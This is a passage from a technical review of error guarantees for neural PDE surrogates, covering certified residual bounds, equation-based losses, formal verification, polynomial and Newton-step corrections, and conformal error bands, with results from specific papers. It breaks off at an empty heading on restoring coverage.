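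In the two-dimensional Poisson problem, the stability constant for the worst-case error is only 1/8. The bound can still be loose, because fine ripples in the approximate solution can again produce a large residual. Here the residual reached 2.9, although the solution was wrong by only 0.005.

The Burgers equation, u_t + uu_x = νu_xx, adds growth over time. If v is the network's prediction, the L² error satisfies

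d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ γ(t)‖e‖ + ‖r‖.

The growth rate γ is largest where v falls steeply in x, and viscosity reduces it. Hsiang and colleagues compute an upper limit on γ from the network's prediction, so this estimate, unlike the earlier one for Navier–Stokes, does not require the true solution. The limits on γ ranged from 1.5 to 9.6 and allowed the error to grow by a factor of up to 105 in total. The initial error of at most 0.0023 could thus grow to 0.24, and the accumulated residual accounts for the rest of the bound. The calculation is very pessimistic because it assumes that the error always has the fastest-growing shape.

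### A chaotic equation and a weather model

For chaotic equations, the solution bound fails completely, but the residual bound can still reveal a bad prediction. Hsiang and colleagues trained a neural operator to advance the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, by 0.1 time units, then fed its output back into it 25 times. The solution bound fails here because the stability estimate multiplies errors by at least e²⁰, or about 500 million, over the first eight steps alone. The certified residual stayed below 10 for those eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11. Its upper and lower limits remained close together, so the jump came from the network and not from the bounding method. A plot of the solution might not show the problem, because the amplitude still looked moderate.

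The largest network they certified is a pretrained global weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its six-hour forecast for an afternoon in July 2023 does not exceed 47.240 °C anywhere in a latitude–longitude box around California. The forecast's highest value at the grid points was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor.

This certificate bounds the network's output but not its difference from the actual weather, so a forecast five degrees too hot could have received an equally tight bound. No residual is available either, because the model learned from weather records and has no closed-form equation to check. The input data exist only on a grid, so the certificate applies to one smooth function fitted to them. Hsiang and colleagues could not cover uncertainty in the input, because their bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers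 when the input may vary, and this model has eight layers.

All of these certificates include integration errors but leave out the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Hsiang and colleagues leave those to future work.

### Training on a loss that measures the error

One can train a network on a loss that is provably close to the error, rather than bound the error afterward with a pessimistic estimate. Not every loss based on the equation is close to the error. Some methods multiply the residual by a finite number of test functions and integrate. Führer and Rojas (2025), in *A posteriori analysis of neural network approximations of partial differential equations*, explain that such a loss gives only a lower bound on the error and can go to zero while the error stays the same. For example, the earlier finite-element solution for the load 400π² sin(20πx) has zero loss but misses the true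 solution entirely. They add a second term, a residual measured cell by cell, and prove that the sum bounds the error from above up to an unspecified constant. The user can monitor this sum during training or include it in the loss.

Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2025), in *Variationally correct operator learning*, rewrite the equation so that an ordinary L² loss is enough. For the string, this means looking for two functions, the sag v and its slope σ, and minimizing

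J = ‖σ − v′‖² + ‖σ′ + f‖².

The first term is zero if σ really is the slope of v, and the second if it balances the load. Let E² be the sum of ‖(v − u)′‖², ‖σ − u′‖² and ‖(σ − u′)′‖². If v is zero at both ends, integration by parts shows that

½E² ≤ J ≤ 2E².

The error E is therefore between 0.71 and 1.41 times √J. The earlier ripple of height 0.001 had a residual of 99. If σ is the true slope, √J equals the L² error in the slope of v, which is 0.22. The constants are worse for materials with varying conductivity and depend on the ratio of the highest to the lowest conductivity.

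These inequalities hold only if the functions meet the boundary conditions and σ has no jumps that would make σ′ undefined. An ordinary neural operator does not guarantee this. Qiu and colleagues therefore compress 500 or 1,000 fine finite-element solutions into a small reduced basis, in which every combination of the basis functions meets the conditions, and train a network to predict the coefficients. Training requires no further solved examples, because the loss is computed from the equation.

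They compared this reduced-basis operator with an FNO trained on solutions. In the table, the first measure covers the values of the solution and its flux, and the second also covers the solution's slopes and the divergence of the flux:

| Problem | FNO, values only | Reduced basis, values only | FNO, with derivatives | Reduced basis, with derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | 1.8% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 1.9% |
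| Flow through rock | 3.3% | 6.4% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| Elastic beam | 1.2% | 2.5% | 43.0% | 3.9% |

The FNO predicted the solution's values more accurately than the reduced-basis operator did, but it was much less accurate when the error measure included derivatives. The comparison somewhat favors the reduced-basis operator, because the FNO returned only values at grid points and Qiu and colleagues had to reconstruct its derivatives from those values.

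On 500 test cases for each problem, the ratio of the error to the square root of the loss clustered near 1. The loss is thus a far better guide to the error than the certified bounds for the Helmholtz and Burgers networks. It still gives an estimate rather than a certified bound, because the constants for these problems are unspecified. In this implementation, evaluating the loss for a new material also requires assembling a matrix on the fine mesh, which reduces the surrogate's speed advantage. This took 0.22 seconds for a heat-conduction problem that a direct solver handled in 1.76 seconds, and 1.4 seconds for the beam, which took the solver 3.2 seconds.

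The method works for problems whose solutions a small basis can represent. Qiu and colleagues expect it to extend to diffusion over time, but not readily to waves or fast transport, where the basis would have to be very large.

### Proving physical properties exactly

Logical verification avoids loose bounds. On a fixed grid, an FNO with fixed weights and ReLU activations is a piecewise linear function. In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) translate such networks into formulas for Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. The solver either proves a property for every allowed input, returns an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

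The ten networks tested had 85 to 117 parameters and used grids of 8 to 32 points. They modeled a substance that drifts, spreads and decays, so its concentration should never become negative and its total mass should never increase. Z3 proved that two purely linear networks, on grids of 8 and 16 points, keep concentrations nonnegative for all smooth inputs of at least 0.1. Among the four networks with ReLU, it found a violation of nonnegativity in one and ran out of time on the other three. Even the smallest of these four had 16 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 65,536 on–off patterns. All ten networks could increase the total mass by more than the tolerance of 0.05.

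A faster encoding handles networks with up to 3,249 parameters, but it replaces part of the network with a constant, so its proofs do not apply to the original network. An FNO of practical size, with 128 grid points and 32 channels, would need matrices of at least 4,096 × 4,096, far beyond what Z3 can handle. Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest specialized network verifiers instead. Even a successful proof of this kind does not bound the solution error, because a network can predict concentrations that are all positive but inaccurate.

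### What a user can do about a large bound

An a priori bound shows how fine the mesh must be for a given accuracy, but a bound computed after training does not show how to reach that accuracy. Suppose a user needs an error of 0.001 on the Helmholtz problem and obtains the certified bound of 18.03. Using more integration cells tightens the enclosure of the same network, but could lower the bound only to about 17.99. A larger network or longer training may reduce the residual, but no theorem gives the network size or training time needed.

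Classical a posteriori bounds are more useful because they also guide refinement, by showing which cells to split or which solution to add to a reduced basis. The operator of Qiu and colleagues partly shares this advantage. They bound its expected squared error by a sum of terms, some of which the user can shrink with a finer mesh, a larger basis or more training inputs. The theorem gives no rate for two other terms, the error of the best available network and the optimization error.

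## Correcting a network with polynomials or a classical solver step

A certificate bounds a trained network's error but does not reduce it. To reduce the error, a user can correct the network's prediction with a classical method. Some methods add polynomials to the network and solve for their coefficients, while others start from the network's prediction and take one step of a nonlinear solver. Both can reduce the error by several orders of magnitude on suitable problems.

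### Why trained networks stop short of high precision

In *DeePoly*, Liu and Yong (2025) trained tanh networks to reproduce y = x. The networks had one to three hidden layers with one to three neurons each. The best one had a mean error of about 0.00004, using double-precision arithmetic and L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature. With Adam, a common optimizer that doesn't estimate curvature, the best error was 0.0008.

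Much better networks exist. For x between −1 and 1, the single neuron 1000 · tanh(0.001x) differs from x by at most about 0.0000003. Training rarely finds such a network because the product of the two weights has to be almost exactly 1. Changing the inner weight from 0.001 to 0.00101 raises the largest error to 0.01.

Fitting a straight line is an important test because every smooth function is nearly straight on a small enough cell. Suppose a network can fit a line only to within 0.00004 of its height. If we divide the region into cells and rescale the network on each one, halving the cell width only halves this error. With polynomials of degree 5, halving the width reduces the error about 64-fold.

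Networks with so few neurons are a weak test, but the error of larger ones also levels off. *BWLer (Part 1)*, a post by Liu and Baig of the *BWLer* (2025) team, reports that networks fitted to sin(4x) stalled at a relative error of around 10⁻⁸. Using up to 1,000 times as many parameters reduced the error by only one or two orders of magnitude. Polynomials with a few dozen coefficients reached about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of double precision.

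An error of 10⁻⁸ would satisfy most users, and PINNs usually have much larger errors. Most of a typical PINN's error must therefore come from training on the equation, not from this plateau.

### DeePoly

DeePoly combines a briefly trained network with polynomials:

1. Train an ordinary PINN until its loss is moderately small, around 0.001.
2. Freeze the hidden layers. The outputs of the last one, ξ₁(x) to ξ_N(x), become fixed functions called features.
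3. Divide the region into cells and add a set of polynomials on each cell.
4. On each cell, write the solution as a weighted sum of the features and the polynomials. Find all the weights by linear least squares, so that the residuals at the sample points, the boundary errors and the mismatches between cells are as small as possible.
5. If the result is not accurate enough, divide the region into more cells and solve again.

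The features are frozen only after training has adapted them to the solution, and the trial set is then linear. For nonlinear equations, the method replaces a term such as u · ∂u/∂x with v · ∂u/∂x, where v is the previous approximation, and repeats the linear solve without retraining the network.

Liu and Yong tested the method on two Poisson problems on the unit square, with 10 × 10 cells, 25 features and polynomials of degree 5 in each variable. They also tested it, with 20 cells in space, on a steep front, tanh(100(x − 0.3)), moving at a constant speed.

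| Problem | PINN, largest test error | DeePoly, largest test error | PINN, time | DeePoly, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, solution sin(πx) cos(πy) | 0.0045 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 14 s | 18 s |
| Poisson, solution sin(4πx) cos(4πy) | 0.0017 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 35 s | 49 s |
| Moving steep front | 0.0040 | 0.0021 | 17 s | 17 s |

#### What the polynomials could do alone

Classical approximation theory shows how much of this accuracy the polynomials could supply without a network. On a cell of width h, the best polynomial of degree 5 misses a function u of one variable by at most

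h⁶ · max|u⁽⁶⁾| / (2¹¹ · 6!).

For h = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sin(πx) and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for sin(4πx), and the actual best errors are close to these values. DeePoly's errors are about 300,000 times smaller for sin(πx) and several hundred times smaller for sin(4πx), so the features clearly contributed.

The trained features may have helped just by giving each cell more functions to combine. Polynomials of degree 8 in each variable could represent both solutions at least as accurately as DeePoly did, without a network. Liu and Yong compare DeePoly only with PINNs, so their results don't show whether training the features was worthwhile on these smooth problems.

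A network should be more useful where the solution is steep, because polynomials tend to oscillate there. In a test without a PDE, Liu and Yong fitted a function with a jump. With 27 cells, the mean error fell from 0.0032 to 0.0000014, and they saw no oscillations. But for the moving front, DeePoly reduced the mean error only about sevenfold and the largest error by half. Liu and Yong attribute this smaller improvement to ill-conditioning, in which small errors in the linear system cause large errors in its solution.

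#### Where a guarantee would come from

Liu and Yong write that DeePoly inherits the convergence guarantees of polynomial approximation. In their theoretical section, they discuss how well polynomials approximate functions and report the y = x experiment, but they do not prove an error bound for a PDE.

Adding network features to the polynomials can't make the best available approximation worse, because the polynomials remain in the trial set. A poor first network does not prevent an accurate solution when the polynomials suffice on their own. But a convergence proof must also show that the least-squares solve finds a nearly best approximation. As with kernel collocation, this requires an inverse inequality and enough sample points. Any finite set of frozen smooth features satisfies some inverse inequality, but its constant depends on the trained weights, so the user does not know it in advance.

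As with other grid-based methods, the amount of computation rises steeply with the dimension, and the number of polynomials per cell grows exponentially too. Liu and Yong suggest splitting only the cells that need it and omitting unnecessary polynomial terms.

### Training the polynomials with the network

*Polynomial-Augmented Neural Networks (PANNs) with Weak Orthogonality Constraints* (Cooley, Zhe and colleagues, 2024) adds a weighted sum of polynomials to a neural network's output and trains both parts together. A penalty discourages the two parts from representing the same functions, and the method drops unneeded polynomials during training to limit computation in high-dimensional problems.

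Cooley and colleagues report PDE errors orders of magnitude below those of ordinary PINNs. They also tried fitting either the network or the polynomials first and then fitting the other to what remained, but this worked less well. DeePoly avoids this sequential fitting because its linear solve refits the weights on the network's features along with the polynomial coefficients. Training the network and polynomials together keeps the hidden layers adaptable, but the problem is still nonconvex, so adding polynomials does not remove the optimization error.

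#### BWLer

BWLer represents the solution by its values f₁, f₂, … at fixed grid points x₁, x₂, …, called nodes. In one dimension, the polynomial through these values is

f(x) = [Σ wⱼfⱼ/(x − xⱼ)] / [Σ wⱼ/(x − xⱼ)],

where the weights wⱼ depend only on the nodes. With well-chosen nodes, this formula is numerically stable even for high degrees. In one version of BWLer, a network predicts the node values. In the other, called explicit BWLer, there is no network, and training adjusts the node values directly.

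Liu and Baig report in *BWLer (Part 2)* that the first version reduced the relative error from 0.52 to 0.0003 on a wave equation and from 0.0040 to 0.0004 on a reaction equation. On a convection equation, it reduced the error from 1.14, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, to 0.04. Explicit BWLer reached errors between 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ on equations of these three types, compared with 0.0007 to 0.013 for the best published PINNs. These comparisons did not match training time or the number of parameters.

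Explicit BWLer is essentially a classical spectral method in which an optimizer adjusts the unknowns. For smooth solutions, spectral theory guarantees that an accurate polynomial exists, but not that the optimizer finds it. For a linear equation, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, but the loss may still be severely ill-conditioned. With the usual Chebyshev nodes, the condition number of the second-derivative matrix grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of nodes. Squaring the residual in the loss squares this condition number, so doubling the number of nodes makes the loss's condition number about 256 times larger, and ordinary gradient descent needs about 256 times as many steps.

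This is why explicit BWLer needs an optimizer that uses curvature. Replacing the exact polynomial derivatives with finite differences improves the conditioning but adds discretization error. For linear equations, a classical code would solve for the node values directly, without an optimizer.

BWLer's advantage is smaller for steep solutions and irregular regions. Explicit BWLer lowered the error from 0.013 to 0.005 on Burgers' equation and from 0.012 to 0.011 on a two-dimensional Poisson problem. In both cases, training took up to 100 times as long as for a standard PINN.

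### A direct solve around the trained network

Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*, need no polynomials. They ask how the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly, and use these responses as basis functions. If v(x) is the trained network and θⱼ its weights, the refined answer is

v(x) + Σ (∂v(x)/∂θⱼ) · δⱼ.

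A direct linear solver finds δⱼ. To keep the problem small, the method allows only combinations of weight changes that affect the output strongly. It adds the correction to the output and leaves the network's weights unchanged, because changing them by δⱼ generally gives a different result and may increase the error.

When the network's mean squared error leveled off at about 10⁻⁶ in fitting sin(πx) sin(πy), this correction reduced it to nearly 10⁻¹² in less than a second. Cao and Zhang also tried Adam, L-BFGS and two classical iterative solvers on the linearized problem. All four stalled at errors well above the direct solver's, even in runs of up to a million iterations. Cao and Zhang attribute the difference to ill-conditioning. Local minima can't explain it, because the linearized problem is convex. A proof that training avoids local minima would therefore not be enough to guarantee high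 accuracy in a practical number of steps.

They also corrected neural operators trained on the equation alone. The average error fell about 240-fold for a simple linear equation, 30-fold for Burgers, 10-fold for a reaction–diffusion equation and 8-fold for a transport equation. Each correction took between 0.04 and 6.9 seconds. The method gives no error bound, and for Burgers the worst initial predictions still had relatively large errors after correction. The linearized residual there differs too much from the true one, so a small linearized residual does not imply an accurate solution. Including more weight changes improves the result until rounding errors make it worse.

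### One Newton step on the residual

Newton's method repeatedly linearizes a nonlinear equation, like the Gauss–Newton iteration in Gaussian-process solvers. It normally starts from a simple guess, but it can also start from a network's prediction. Take the earlier equation −u″ + u³ = f with u = 0 at both ends of the string, and let v be a prediction that is also zero at both ends. If u = v + d, then the missing part d satisfies

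−d″ + 3v²d + 3vd² + d³ = −r,

where r = −v″ + v³ − f is the residual. When d is small, d² and d³ are much smaller. Dropping them gives a linear equation for an approximate correction c:

−c″ + 3v²c = −r.

The corrected answer is v + c. Its remaining error, d − c, satisfies the same linear equation with the load −(3vd² + d³). The term with 3v² works like a row of springs under the string and can only reduce the sag, so the earlier stability estimate still applies:

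|d − c| ≤ max|3vd² + d³| / 8.

If v is at most 1 in size and its error is at most 0.01, the corrected error is at most 0.000038. If the original error is 0.001, the bound falls to about 0.0000004. But if the original error is 2, the bound is 2.5, so the correction may make the answer worse.

#### A condition the user can check

The user doesn't know d but can compute c. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem uses the size of the first correction and a bound on how fast the linearized equation changes to prove that the iteration converges. In this example, if |v| is at most 1 and |c| is at most 0.37, the theorem implies that the true solution differs from v by at most twice the largest value of |c|. If |c| is at most 0.005, for instance, the prediction's error is at most 0.01 and the corrected error is at most 0.000038.

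One linear solve can therefore give both a better answer and an error bound, but the bound is guaranteed only if the user also bounds the error of the linear solve. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) gives a more general bound of this kind for neural operators. Its constants come from the PDE and do not depend on the training, but the bound applies only to predictions within a certain distance of the solution.

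In practice, a code solves the linear equation with finite elements, so repeated corrections approach the finite-element solution on that mesh, not the exact solution. Classical theory bounds the remaining error, and the user can reduce it by refining the mesh. The correction thus provides a refinement parameter that a trained neural operator lacks, but it requires running a classical solver for every new input.

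For a linear equation, starting from the network's output does not reduce the solver's work. With −u″ = f, the first correction is exactly u − v, so any starting guess v gives the same answer.

#### Accuracy and speed in two tests

*Residual-Based Error Correction for Neural Operator Accelerated Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Cao, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues, 2022) tested one such correction on two nonlinear problems. The first was a two-dimensional equation with a u³ term and a conductivity that varied from place to place. In the second, a force stretched a rubber-like sheet of varying stiffness.

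Neural operators trained on 100 to 6,912 solutions stopped improving at about 90% accuracy in the first problem and 95% in the second, where accuracy dropped slightly with the largest training set. One correction brought every network close to 100%. For the best network, the largest pointwise error fell from around 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in the first problem and from around 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in the second.

Cao and colleagues used the networks to infer the stiffness of the sheet from noisy measurements at 100 points. The sheet had three stiff regions. Without correction, a network trained on 1,612 solutions put two of them in the wrong place, and one trained on 6,912 did worse than one trained on 3,225. With correction, all three networks located the regions well.

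The correction removed most of the networks' speed advantage. Excluding training time, the networks alone were more than 100 times as fast as the full solver, but with a correction they were about 2.5 times as fast in the first problem and about 10 times as fast in the second. A full Newton solve takes several linear solves and the correction takes one, so the speedup with a correction is roughly the number of Newton steps that the network replaces.

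Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that covers all inputs at once. If the network's worst-case error is below a certain threshold, the worst-case error after correction is at most a constant times the square of the original worst-case error. Ordinary training minimizes an average error, so it does not ensure that the worst-case error is below the threshold.

### When the first prediction is poor

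*Residual-Based Error Corrector Operator to Enhance Accuracy and Reliability* (Jha, 2023) shows that the corrected error is at most K/2 times the square of the original error. Here K is a measure of how strongly the equation curves away from its linearization, multiplied by the most that solving the linearized equation can amplify a residual. A correction is therefore guaranteed to reduce the error if K/2 times the original error is less than 1. Near resonance, the amplification is large, so the original prediction must be much more accurate for this guarantee to hold.

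Jha first tested 20 neural operators on a heat equation with a u³ term, using inputs drawn like the training data. The average errors were 2% to 9% before correction and 0.02% to 0.08% afterward. More accurate networks did not consistently give more accurate corrected answers. In one pair, increasing the training set from 256 to 4,096 solutions cut the original error from 5.6% to 2.3%, but the corrected error rose from 0.06% to 0.08%. Something other than the network's error apparently limited the corrected accuracy there, perhaps the tolerance of the solver that produced the reference solutions.

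A harder test was the design problem of distributing a conducting material over a square plate with two holes so as to minimize a weighted average of the temperature on the outer edge. An optimizer adjusted the distribution step by step, using a neural operator to predict each temperature field, and soon reached designs unlike the random ones in the training data.

The designs from 20 uncorrected networks had errors of 64% to 81% relative to the design found using the full solver, although the same networks had average errors of only 4% to 13% on random materials. Sixteen times as much training data reduced the design errors only slightly, but a correction at each step reduced them to between 2.5% and 7%.

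This is encouraging evidence that a correction can improve predictions far from the training data. In the final designs, the networks' temperature errors ranged from 9% to 35%, and correction reduced them to at most 1.2%. However, the equation is a favorable case because its linearized version always has exactly one solution. That is not guaranteed for an equation with several solutions, such as one for a buckling beam, and Newton's method may then fail or converge to the wrong solution.

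Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, show that in ill-conditioned systems, lowering the residual may not improve the solution much. They also find that methods that reduce the residual by gradient descent or Gauss–Newton steps have the same computational demands and instability as those optimizers. Their method feeds the residual at every point back into the network, which learns how to correct its prediction. It worked better than the residual-minimizing methods on equations and parameters outside the training data, with the largest advantage in ill-conditioned cases. But a learned correction lacks the convergence guarantee that Newton's method has near a solution.

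### Learning the Newton step itself

The linear solve takes the most computation in a Newton step, so several methods replace it with a trained network. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (2026) describes one by Hao and colleagues, the Newton-informed neural operator. The network takes the current approximation and returns the update that Newton's method would make. From different starting guesses, it can find several solutions of the same equation, including ones absent from the training data.

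Bacho, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Operator Learning at Machine Precision*, introduced a method called CHONKNORIS that learns how to compute the update from the residual. Let J be the linearized equation, written as a matrix, and r the current residual. A Newton update δ solves Jδ = −r. To make the calculation more stable, a regularized version instead solves

(JᵀJ + λI)δ = −Jᵀr,

where λ is a small positive number. The matrix on the left is symmetric and can be written as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, called a Cholesky factorization. CHONKNORIS trains a model to predict such factors, which are then easy to apply to a residual.

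The predicted factors need only moderate accuracy. If each update removes 90% of the error, 12 updates reduce an initial error of 0.1 to 10⁻¹³. The method computes a new residual from the equation after each update, so inaccurate factors slow convergence but do not change the discrete solution it converges to. By contrast, according to *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), operators that predict the solution directly typically have errors of at least 0.1%.

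Bacho and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear elliptic equation, Burgers' equation, flow through porous material and several inverse problems, including one from seismic imaging, and report errors near machine precision. They prove that the iteration converges if the predicted factors are accurate enough. This is a much weaker requirement than predicting the solution to machine precision, but a user still has to know that the network meets it for a new input.

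Regularization can also slow the iteration. In a direction where J multiplies the error by σ, even an exact regularized update leaves a fraction λ/(σ² + λ) of that error. If σ² is 100 times smaller than λ, each step removes only about 1% of the error in that direction, and a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps. The triangular factors can also be large. On a 64 × 64 grid, the solution has 4,096 values but a full triangular factor has about 8.4 million entries, so large problems need a compressed or sparse form.

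A safer way to use a network is to let it supply only the starting guess and then run the classical Newton solver until it converges. The network then affects the number of steps but not the accuracy of the result. *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (2026) compared this with using a network inside the Newton loop, in a small test where the network's training was deliberately stopped early. The solver with the network inside its loop oscillated severely, while the one with only a network starting guess kept Newton's usual fast convergence. The speedup was trivial because the ordinary Newton solver already converged in fewer than 20 iterations.

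## Error bars calibrated on held-out solutions

Split conformal prediction runs the classical solver only in advance, on a batch of held-out cases, whereas a Newton correction requires a linear solve for every new input. The surrogate's errors on the held-out cases set the width of an error band around every later prediction. The band takes almost no computation and works for any equation and any network, but it provides only a coverage statement, not an error bound.

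### From 99 errors to a band

To calibrate error bars for a neural operator trained on the string problem, the user freezes the operator, draws 99 new loads from the distribution it will be used on, and solves the equation for each. Each load's score is the largest absolute difference between the prediction and the solver's answer at any grid point. For 90% coverage, the user takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.004, every later prediction gets a band of ±0.004.

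The proof only counts ranks. Add the score of one new load to the 99 others. If all 100 loads come from the same distribution and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within the band exactly when its rank is at most 90, which has a probability of 90%. In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the user takes the score with rank

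k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases. With eight, k is 9, which exceeds the number of scores, so only an infinitely wide band has the guarantee. Ibrahim, Burger and Jonathan (2026), in *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators*, warn against using the largest available score instead. With a single calibration case, a band that wide covers a new case only half the time.

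The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the network, so even a surrogate that returned zero for every load would get a valid band, about as wide as the solutions are large. The number of calibration cases is not a refinement parameter, because adding cases doesn't narrow the band. Its half-width settles at the error that 90% of cases stay below.

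The number of calibration cases affects how far a user can trust the 90%. That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that, for independent cases without ties, the coverage of a particular calibrated band follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 99 cases, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so an unlucky user may have a band that covers only 85% of new cases. For 999 cases, the standard deviation is 1 point.

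### Covering a whole solution

A solution has values at many points, so "90% coverage" can refer to each point separately or to the whole solution. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray et al., 2024) calibrates each grid cell separately, which works even for outputs with more than 20 million values. Each cell's band contains the true value in at least 90% of cases, but most solutions may still fall outside the band in at least one cell. If the errors in 100 cells were independent, all 100 bands would contain the true values only about 0.003% of the time. Errors in neighboring cells are usually correlated, so the real figure is higher, but the cell-by-cell guarantee doesn't specify it.

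Scoring by the largest error covers all grid points at once, but one difficult spot can widen the band everywhere. In *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025) get smaller sets by finding the main patterns in the surrogate's errors. They then enclose the strengths of these patterns in a many-sided shape and calibrate how far they can shrink it. For an FNO on the Burgers equation, they used 1,025 solved cases to find the patterns and another 500 to calibrate. The sets were at least 13 times smaller than those from a largest-error score, measured by the average area of their two-dimensional projections. Across tests on the Burgers, wave and Navier–Stokes equations, the sets contained the whole solution in 87% to 91% of cases, against a target of 90%.

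The guarantee has a small gap because Gray and colleagues bound the minor error patterns with a box that contains every calibration error, and a new error may fall outside it. In their tests, they count such cases as misses, so the measured coverage accounts for them.

Stent and Boullé use a weaker requirement, that the band contain the solution at at least 90% of the grid points. They train a second network to predict the size of the first one's error at each point. For each calibration case, they divide the actual error by the predicted error at every point. The case's score is the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. The band is the predicted error multiplied by the score of rank k, so it is wider where the second network predicts larger errors.

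For Darcy flow, a model of groundwater in rock, Stent and Boullé used 2,000 solutions to train the first network, 1,000 to train the second and 500 to calibrate. The multiplier was between 1.4 and 1.9 on grids from 12 × 12 to 84 × 84. An earlier method of this type, from *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2024), adds a safety margin for the points between grid nodes. On the same networks, its bands were 2.4 times as wide as theirs on the coarsest grid and 1.2 times as wide on the finest. Over 3,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, the coverage of Stent and Boullé's bands closely followed the predicted distribution around 90%.

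Stent and Boullé obtained the same coverage for a Navier–Stokes problem on which the network's relative error was about 13%, because the bands were wide. The average half-width was 0.354 on both the 32 × 32 and the 64 × 64 grid, although they trained new networks for each.

### Errors that the band can miss

The misses may all fall on one kind of input. Suppose a surrogate for the string is accurate to 0.001 on smooth loads, which make up 95% of all cases, and wrong by 0.1 on sharply peaked ones. With a large calibration set, the half-width will be at most 0.001. The band covers 90% of all loads and none of the peaked ones. Scaling the band with a predicted error helps if the prediction is good, but *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) notes that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

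The scores also measure the distance to the solver's answer, which itself only approximates the PDE's solution, as Gopakumar and colleagues point out. A simple finite-difference solver with ten cells overestimates the solution sin(πx) by 0.8%. A surrogate that copied this solver to within 0.001 would get a band of about ±0.001, which would miss the true peak. More calibration data from the same solver would not reveal this error.

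*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for solved cases by calibrating the residual. The calibrated band describes how far a prediction violates the equation, so the user still needs a stability estimate to relate that violation to the error in the solution. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) keeps the solved cases and uses the residual only to decide where the band should be wider.

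Calibration at grid nodes also leaves the points between them unchecked. The earlier ripple 5 sin(100πx) is zero at every node of a grid with spacing 0.01, so its score is zero. Stent and Boullé tested how their Darcy bands transfer to a 420 × 420 grid. When they ran the networks directly on the fine grid, coverage was zero, whichever grid they had calibrated on. When they interpolated the coarse output instead, coverage was near zero for calibration grids up to 42 × 42 and reached the target only at 84 × 84.

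### When the inputs change

The most serious failure occurs when the loads in use differ from those in calibration. Take a surrogate for the string that solves every load exactly, except that it ignores waves above frequency 12, like the FNO with a cutoff of 12 described earlier. The calibration loads are

f(x) = sin(πx) + b · sin(13πx),

with b drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The surrogate's largest error is b/(13π)², or 0.0006b. A 90% band therefore has a half-width of about 0.00054 and covers the loads with b up to 0.9.

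Coverage falls to 45% if b later ranges from 0 to 2, and to zero if it ranges from 1 to 2. The output doesn't show this drop, because the surrogate returns the same prediction and the same band for every b. Such changes are typical for PDEs. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a shift in the input functions as a change in the weight of each frequency.

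Ibrahim and colleagues measured such a collapse. For each input, their method runs an FNO with only as many Fourier modes as it needs to stay within an error budget, with a target coverage of 90%. On the Burgers equation with the training viscosity of 0.01, it met the budget on all 200 cases used for calibration. At viscosities of 0.001 and 0.1, it met the budget on none of the 200 cases at each viscosity, and the full network's average error was about 250 and 1,150 times as large, respectively, as at the training viscosity. The network receives only the initial state, so its input does not show that the viscosity has changed. The method compares each reduced version of the network with the full one, and the two can agree while both are wrong. At a viscosity of 0.001, it used 7.3 of the 16 modes on average, the same as at the training viscosity.

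These shifts are severe, but even a small share of shifted cases matters. When they made up 20% of the inputs, coverage was 80%.

#### Calibrated bands and certificates on the same predictions

Dovelos compared conformal intervals with guaranteed bounds for one output, the electrical impedance between an electrode in heart tissue and a distant ground. A small network predicted the coefficients of a reduced basis from the ratio of two conductivities and, in a second version, the electrode's length. It returned an electric potential with the correct boundary values and a current that conserves charge exactly. The potential's energy gives a lower bound on the impedance, and the current's energy gives an upper bound.

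| Test inputs | Conformal intervals that contain the true value | Certified intervals that contain it | Width of certified intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 | at most 0.002% |
| Outside the training range | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0.3% to 25% |

The conformal intervals targeted 90% coverage and used only 20 or 24 calibration cases. Outside the training range, the errors were at least nine times the calibrated half-width. The certified intervals widened as the predictions got worse. Checking each prediction took about a second, while making it took about a millisecond.

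The comparison differed for FNOs that predicted every grid value freely. Their certified intervals were at least 100 times as wide as the impedance, and their conformal intervals were 1.8 to 3.6 times as wide. Neither kind of interval is useful in practice. The conformal intervals covered 10 or 12 of the 12 tests inside the training range, depending on the training loss, and again covered none outside it.

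#### Restoring coverage

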